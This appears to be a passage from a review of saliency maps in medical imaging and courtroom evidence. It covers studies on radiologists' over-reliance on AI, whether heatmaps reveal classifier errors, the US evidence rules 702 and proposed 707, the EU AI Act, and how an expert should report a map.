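*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a similar saving in time. With Grad-CAM maps, three radiologists improved from 96.7% to 99.9% accuracy on 912 CT images and took about 25% less time. However, they always read the images first without the maps and then again with them, so some of the improvement may come from familiarity.

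In a larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists diagnosed 16 images. Adding explanations to the AI support raised their balanced accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. The explanations contained detailed dermatological information, so the gain doesn't show how much a plain heatmap would have helped.

### Following the AI when it is wrong

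Doctors can rely too heavily on an AI's answer even without a saliency map. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a simulated AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined brain scans, some with false AI marks. The table splits both groups by experience.

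| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans called unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Experience reduced the effect in both studies, but very experienced radiologists still made many more mistakes when the mammography suggestions were wrong. The aneurysm study had only nine readers, too few to show that experienced doctors are unaffected.

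Individuals also differ in how strongly they follow the AI, and an average can hide this. *Eye-Tracking as a Tool to Quantify the Effects of CAD Display* (2025) compares three radiologists' readings of chest X-rays in two sessions, apparently with the AI display only in the first. On cases that the AI got wrong, one radiologist was right 16.7% of the time in the first session and 62.5% in the second. The other two were equally accurate in both sessions.

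A saliency map could reduce over-reliance if it made the AI's mistakes visible, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Several studies in Müller's review found that maps made people agree with the AI more often without making them more accurate. In one, well-placed maps increased agreement whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Can a map reveal a mistake on a chest X-ray?

A doctor can recognise a classifier's wrong answer from its saliency map only if the maps for right and wrong answers look different. Earlier studies mostly tested whether maps marked the right place. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues published a benchmark of chest X-rays on which radiologists had also located the findings. The saliency maps were less accurate than the radiologists.

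In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) used that benchmark and then tested whether the maps could warn of errors. On 520 findings, the radiologists' chosen point fell inside the reference outline 88.8% of the time. Grad-CAM's brightest point did so 57.5% of the time for a convolutional network and 38.1% for a vision transformer. These misses don't show that the maps are unfaithful.

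For the warning test, they measured how strongly each map concentrated on the chest by dividing the chest's share of the heat by its share of the image area. A map with 80% of its heat in a chest region that covers half the image scores 0.8/0.5, or 1.6, while a uniform map scores 1. They compared this ratio with the network's confidence, measured by the distance between its raw score and the decision threshold.

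At the training hospital, the heat score distinguished the convolutional network's correct positive findings from its incorrect ones with an AUC of 0.484, slightly worse than guessing. The network's confidence had an AUC of 0.646. In data from two hospitals in Hanoi, the AUC was 0.618 for the heat score and 0.685 for confidence. Adding the heat score to a warning system calibrated at the training hospital raised the system's AUC by at most 0.011 at any site. It made the warnings worse in Hanoi, because positive findings with concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital but more likely to be right in Hanoi.

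The difference matters for a department deciding which AI findings to trust. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's positive findings were false. Keeping only the half in which the network was most confident reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping only the half with the most concentrated maps reduced it to 50.3%.

No radiologist judged the maps in this test, and the heat score counts heat anywhere in the chest as correct. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's positive findings scored below 1. A radiologist might notice a map that marks the wrong part of a lung, but this score can't detect that error. Results can differ for more localised targets. *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence* found that four programs for diagnosing bowel polyps were more accurate when the heatmap covered more of the polyp. That doesn't show whether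 the heatmap added any information beyond the programs' own confidence.

Chapagai and colleagues also point out that when a network ends in average pooling, a class activation map can't be used as an independent check on its prediction, because the map only breaks the class score down by location.

### Maps of dense breasts

Some patients may receive worse maps than others. Dense breast tissue can hide tumours on a mammogram because it looks white, as many tumours do. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (Jaheen, 2026) examined whether maps are also worse for dense breasts. The study used 1,345 views of breasts with cancer, 632 of them of dense breasts, from a public collection of digitised film mammograms. Radiologists had outlined the lesions. Jaheen trained three convolutional networks to distinguish malignant from benign lesions and computed maps with Grad-CAM, integrated gradients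 and occlusion.

Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on or within 5 millimetres of the lesion in 44% of dense breasts and 58% of the others. A larger lesion is easier to hit by chance, so Jaheen also used a measure that takes its size into account:

lift = log₂ [(E / π) / ((1 − E) / (1 − π))],

where E is the lesion's share of the heat and π is its share of the breast's area. A uniform map scores 0 for a lesion of any size, and each extra bit doubles the heat per pixel in the lesion relative to the rest of the breast. A lesion that covers 2% of the breast and receives 10% of the heat scores about 2.4 bits. To keep the score finite when a lesion receives no heat, Jaheen first mixes in a small amount of a uniform map.

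A control map was made without a classifier, by subtracting a heavily blurred copy of the mammogram from a lightly blurred one. This leaves small spots that stand out from their surroundings. The control map scored 0.44 bits lower in dense breasts than in others, so the lesions in dense breasts were less conspicuous in the images themselves. The table gives the average score in dense breasts minus the average in the others.

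| Map | Unadjusted gap, bits | Gap adjusted for case mix, bits | Unadjusted gap beyond the control's, bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | −0.86 | −0.15 | −0.42 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.62 | +0.10 | −0.18 |
| Occlusion | −1.27 | −0.56 | −0.83 |

After correction for multiple tests, only occlusion's gap was significantly larger than the control's. Differences in lesion type accounted for much of each unadjusted gap. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, were more common in dense breasts (58.7% against 31.8%) and scored 1.81 bits lower than solid lumps. Occlusion's gap was still significant after adjustment for lesion type, mainly because of one network. When Jaheen let the adjustment differ between methods, all three gaps were about −0.2 bits and none was significant. The adjustment may also remove part of density's real effect, if density influences which types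 of lesion radiologists find.

To test whether the classifiers relied on the lesions, Jaheen filled in each lesion from the surrounding tissue and recorded how far the malignancy score fell. He then subtracted the average fall for regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. The classifiers relied less on lesions in dense breasts, before and after adjustment. A map that misses a lesion in a dense breast may therefore be faithful to a classifier that made little use of it. In 94% to 99% of views, a ROAD test lowered the score more by removing the highest-ranked pixels first than by removing the lowest-ranked ones first.

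Jaheen concludes that patients with dense breasts received worse maps largely because of the types of lesion they had, and partly because of the classifiers. The collection contains only lesions that radiologists found, so it leaves out cancers that dense tissue hid completely. The study doesn't test whether the worse maps led doctors to worse decisions.

### What faster maps change for the reader

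In the prostate cancer system, occlusion was so slow that a pathologist needed the map prepared in advance. A map that takes a fraction of a second to compute can appear while the doctor is reading the image, and the doctor can request another for a different diagnosis or a cropped image.

A map shown immediately can influence where the doctor looks first. In the eye-tracking study, the three radiologists first looked at the lesion after 1.9, 2.7 and 1.4 seconds in one session and after 1.0, 1.8 and 0.7 seconds in the other, which appears to be the one with the AI display. But each took 0.8 to 4.6 seconds longer over the whole reading in that session. If a Grad-CAM map takes 0.03 seconds to compute, making it faster will hardly affect the total time. Practice may matter more, since Sayres and colleagues found that AI assistance made grading slower but that times fell during the experiment,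 most sharply with heatmaps.

Requesting several maps can be useful when each one helps answer a different question. Müller describes a display that arranges several maps in a tree and shows how different image areas affect the AI's confidence. People were better at predicting which areas mattered with this display than with a single map. But a doctor who keeps requesting maps until one supports a diagnosis is only selecting evidence that agrees with it. In one study, even AI developers stopped looking for further faults after finding an apparent problem in a few examples.

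Offering several kinds of explanation can also confuse people. In *Evaluation of a Deep Learning and XAI based Facial Phenotyping Tool*, clinicians used the terms "saliency maps" and "region relevance" interchangeably, although they are two different kinds of explanation.

More maps also create more opportunities for mistakes. On the 3,000 X-rays from Hanoi, the convolutional network reported 1,160 findings. If each finding came with a map, radiologists would see about 660 maps of findings that weren't there. Mapping all 12 possible findings on every X-ray would produce 36,000 maps. A department could instead ask doctors to record their own opinion before opening a map, and count how often they changed a right answer to a wrong one after seeing it.

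## Reporting a saliency map as evidence

A saliency map offered in a court case, an appeal or an official decision describes how one classifier behaved on one image. It can support a statement such as "the score depended on this part of the photograph", but it can't show how often the classifier is wrong or whether the classifier is right about that image.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fake photographs and wrongly flags 3% of genuine ones. If 20 of 1,000 photographs are fake, it flags 18 fakes and about 29 genuine photographs. A saliency method can produce a map for each of these 47, and the maps for the genuine photographs may look as convincing as those for the fakes. To judge whether a flagged photograph is fake, an investigator needs the detector's error rates and an estimate of how common fakes are, which the map doesn't provide.

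A map is still useful for deciding what to check next. If it is bright on a logo, the other side has a reason to test whether the detector relies on logos. If it is bright on a shadow, an examiner can check whether the shadow falls the wrong way. Anything the examiner finds there is evidence that doesn't depend on the classifier or the map.

### The American test for expert evidence

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in United States federal courts. Under the version in force since December 2023, the party offering the expert must show that the testimony more likely than not meets four conditions (Garrett, 2025, *AI, Due Process, and Scientific Evidence*). The testimony must help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, and come from reliable principles and methods, and the expert must have applied them reliably to the case.

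Judges assess reliability using factors from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision. *Governing Algorithmic Evidence* (Afroze, 2026) lists testability, peer review, the known or potential error rate and general acceptance. The decision also mentions standards that control how people use the technique. An expert who presents a detector's result with a saliency map relies on two methods, so the factors apply to each separately.

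| Factor | Evidence about the classifier | Evidence about the map |
|---|---|---|
| Testability | Results on images like the disputed one | Change in the score after someone alters the marked area |
| Error rate | Share of genuine images flagged and of fakes missed | Share of images on which the marked area matters no more than a random one |
| Peer review | Published tests of this version | Published tests of the method on this kind of classifier |
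| Standards | A fixed threshold and fixed image preparation | Settings chosen before anyone maps the disputed image |
| General acceptance | Acceptance by forensic examiners for this task | Acceptance that the method supports the stated conclusion |

Testability counts in the map's favour if the expert makes a narrow claim, because anyone with access to the classifier can cover the marked area and measure the change in the score. The classifier itself is harder to test. Afroze points out that good results on a test set don't establish that a network will do well under real conditions.

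A map's error rate is harder to supply, because studies usually report a method's average gain over a random order. An average gain of 0.1 could mean that every image gained 0.1, or that half gained 0.2 and the rest gained nothing. A court is concerned with one image, so the expert should also report how often the method fails.

Programs that share a label such as "Grad-CAM" or "AttnLRP" can compute different maps, so peer review of a saliency method doesn't cover every program that implements it. Many people use Grad-CAM to find faults in classifiers, but this doesn't mean that researchers accept it as proof of why a classifier gave a particular verdict. Korchi and Waga, for example, caution against using it as proof.

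The statement "Replacing this area lowered the score by 0.8" could therefore do fairly well under *Daubert*, while "the network found traces of editing here" would do badly. The committee note to the 2023 amendment, which Garrett reproduces, supports such restraint. It advises forensic experts not to claim complete certainty when their method is subjective, and judging by eye whether a heatmap "matches" a forgery is subjective. It also advises judges to obtain an estimate of the method's error rate where possible.

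### Proposed Rule 707

Rule 702 applies when an expert relies on AI, but it may not apply when a party offers the AI's output without an expert, for instance through an employee who only ran the software. In August 2025 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules, which drafts changes to the federal rules, published a proposed Rule 707 to cover such cases.

The rule is not in force. Furman (2026) explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that the committee revised the draft on 7 May 2026 but decided not to move it forward. The revised version would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law estimated in *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) that a rule in any form was more than three years away. The committee heard from outside experts on 15 October. According to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), they struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions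 from the output of ordinary software. Overley (2026) reported in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that by 3 November officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

The committee's revised draft would apply the four conditions of Rule 702 to AI output offered without an expert witness at trial. The party offering the output would ordinarily have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it, but a court could accept other proof in exceptional circumstances. Under the accompanying note, judges should ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system.

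According to the note, when nobody can explain a system's results, the court should usually find that the party hasn't shown the method to be reliable. A saliency map offered as the missing explanation would show where the score is sensitive, but not that the conclusion is reliable. The note suggests that a party could still meet the requirement by having an expert describe how the developers trained the system and present validation studies with a low error rate. Neither the draft rule nor its note mentions saliency maps.

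The committee has a separate working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Someone who claims that an item is fake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that generative AI fabricated it. The other side would then have to show that the item is more likely than not authentic. A detector's result might help with the first step if its error rates are known, but a saliency map adds little, since the same method produces maps for genuine photographs too. The committee is holding this draft in reserve, partly because only 15 of 931 judges surveyed had dealt with a deepfake issue.

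### The European Union's AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, leaves the admissibility of evidence largely to national law, but it places heavy duties on AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these, including systems that law enforcement authorities, or others acting for them, use to evaluate the reliability of evidence in criminal investigations and prosecutions. A forgery detector in a police laboratory would normally belong in this category, but the same detector in a marketplace's refund department would not, because the marketplace isn't acting for the police.

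Article 13 requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that the organisations using them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy and known limits. Article 86 gives some people the right to a clear and meaningful explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies when the decision is based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. A medical classifier can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, but Article 86 doesn't cover systems that are high-risk only for that reason.

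Neither article, as adopted in 2024, mentions heatmaps. An authority could include a heatmap in its explanation, but the person would also need to know the score, the threshold and how much weight the official gave to the result.

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk obligations in 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) states that compliance had become harder than expected because technical standards and national authorities' preparations were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Afroze's paper, written in May 2026, still gives the earlier date of 2 August 2026.

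Article 13 is one of the high-risk obligations in Chapter III of the Act. The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a section on remedies in Chapter IX, so it may not have moved to the same date. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the changes to the Act, but the regulation itself is authoritative.

Afroze proposes that courts and legislators give these duties a role in court. For example, missing technical documentation would count against admitting a system's output, and missing logs would count as a break in the chain of custody.

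### Whether maps help or mislead a court

One of the concerns Furman's committee raises about AI evidence is that nobody can cross-examine an AI system. Afroze adds that most forensic AI can't be broken down into the transparent, step-by-step method that lawyers normally probe in cross-examination. A saliency map gives the opposing lawyer something specific to ask about. If the map of an X-ray is bright on a metal token in the corner, the lawyer can ask the expert to cover the token and run the classifier again.

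The opposite view is that a map makes a verdict look better supported than it is. Garrett's slides reproduce an example from Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, in which a photograph of a husky has two heatmaps that look much the same, one for "husky" and one for "flute". A jury shown only the "husky" heatmap would probably conclude that the network had recognised the dog. Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions need models people can understand directly, not explanations added afterwards. User studies also suggest that maps can make people agree with an AI whether it is right or wrong.

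A Washington State court raised a related concern in *Washington v. Puloka* (2024) when it excluded AI-enhanced evidence, partly because the evidence could have led to "a time-consuming trial within a trial" about the AI model's process. The case did not involve a saliency map.

Both views have merit, and much depends on whether the other side can run the classifier. Without access, a lawyer can question the expert about the map but can't test the answers. Access is often in dispute. National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) describes vendors as reluctant to reveal their methods. In cases about software that analyses DNA mixtures, Afroze notes, courts in California and Pennsylvania refused to order developers to hand over their source code, while a New Jersey appeal court ordered it in 2021 under a protective order. To test an expert's answers about a saliency map, it would often be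 enough to submit altered images and receive scores, which a vendor can allow without revealing any code.

A saliency map is also more useful for challenging a classifier's verdict than for supporting it. If the map is bright on the allegedly forged area, that is only weak support, because even an edge filter's map can be bright there, but brightness on a logo is a good reason to run another test.

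### What to put in the report

An expert report should let someone else reproduce the map and check the claim based on it. They need the exact version of the classifier because, as Afroze warns, the version that researchers validated may differ from the one that produced the evidence. They also need the original file because, as Kuturin and colleagues found, a detector's result can depend on how software has compressed the image.

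The table fills in the main items for an invented case. A customer sends a photo of a cracked phone, and the detector from the start of this section flags the photo as fake.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Classifier | Version 3.2, with a digital fingerprint of its weights |
| Target score | Raw score for "fake", 2.1; threshold, 1.5 |
| Method and settings | Occlusion, 32-pixel patches, stride of 16 pixels |
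| Layer | None, because occlusion works on the image itself |
| Replacement strategy | Blur for the map; a fill from neighbouring pixels for the check |
| Result on this photograph | Filling the marked area lowers the score by 0.8, to 1.3; filling 200 other areas of the same size lowers it by 0.2 on average |
| Control result on 400 test photographs | The marked area lowers the score by 0.15 more than a random area (95% interval 0.11 to 0.19), but by no more than a random area in 29% of photographs |
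| Second method | Integrated gradients is also bright on the crack, and on the edge of the phone |
| Empty maps | 12 of the 400 test photographs, counted as failures |
| Classifier's errors | Flags 3% of genuine photographs and misses 10% of fakes |

For Grad-CAM, the layer entry would identify the grid the program used to compute the map. The expert should also list any other methods and settings they tried on the disputed photograph, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the map is typical of the results or the most persuasive of them.

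With these results, an expert might be tempted to write:

> The AI detected digital editing around the crack, as the heatmap confirms.

A correct version would be:

> Version 3.2 of the detector classified the photograph as fake. Filling the area around the crack from neighbouring pixels lowered the score from 2.1 to 1.3, below the threshold of 1.5. Filling other areas of the same size lowered it by 0.2 on average. The score therefore depended on the area around the crack more than on most other areas. This does not establish that anyone edited the photograph. In tests, the detector wrongly flagged 3% of genuine photographs.

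The first sentence presents the verdict as correct and, by using "confirms", presents the map as independent evidence, although both come from the same network. If the detector has misclassified an ordinary reflection in the broken glass as editing, a faithful map will still be bright there.

Even in the corrected version, the drop of 0.8 needs careful interpretation. Occlusion marked that area because blurring it lowered the score, so a larger drop there than elsewhere was expected. Using a different fill for the check shows that the drop wasn't specific to blur, but it doesn't make the check fully independent.
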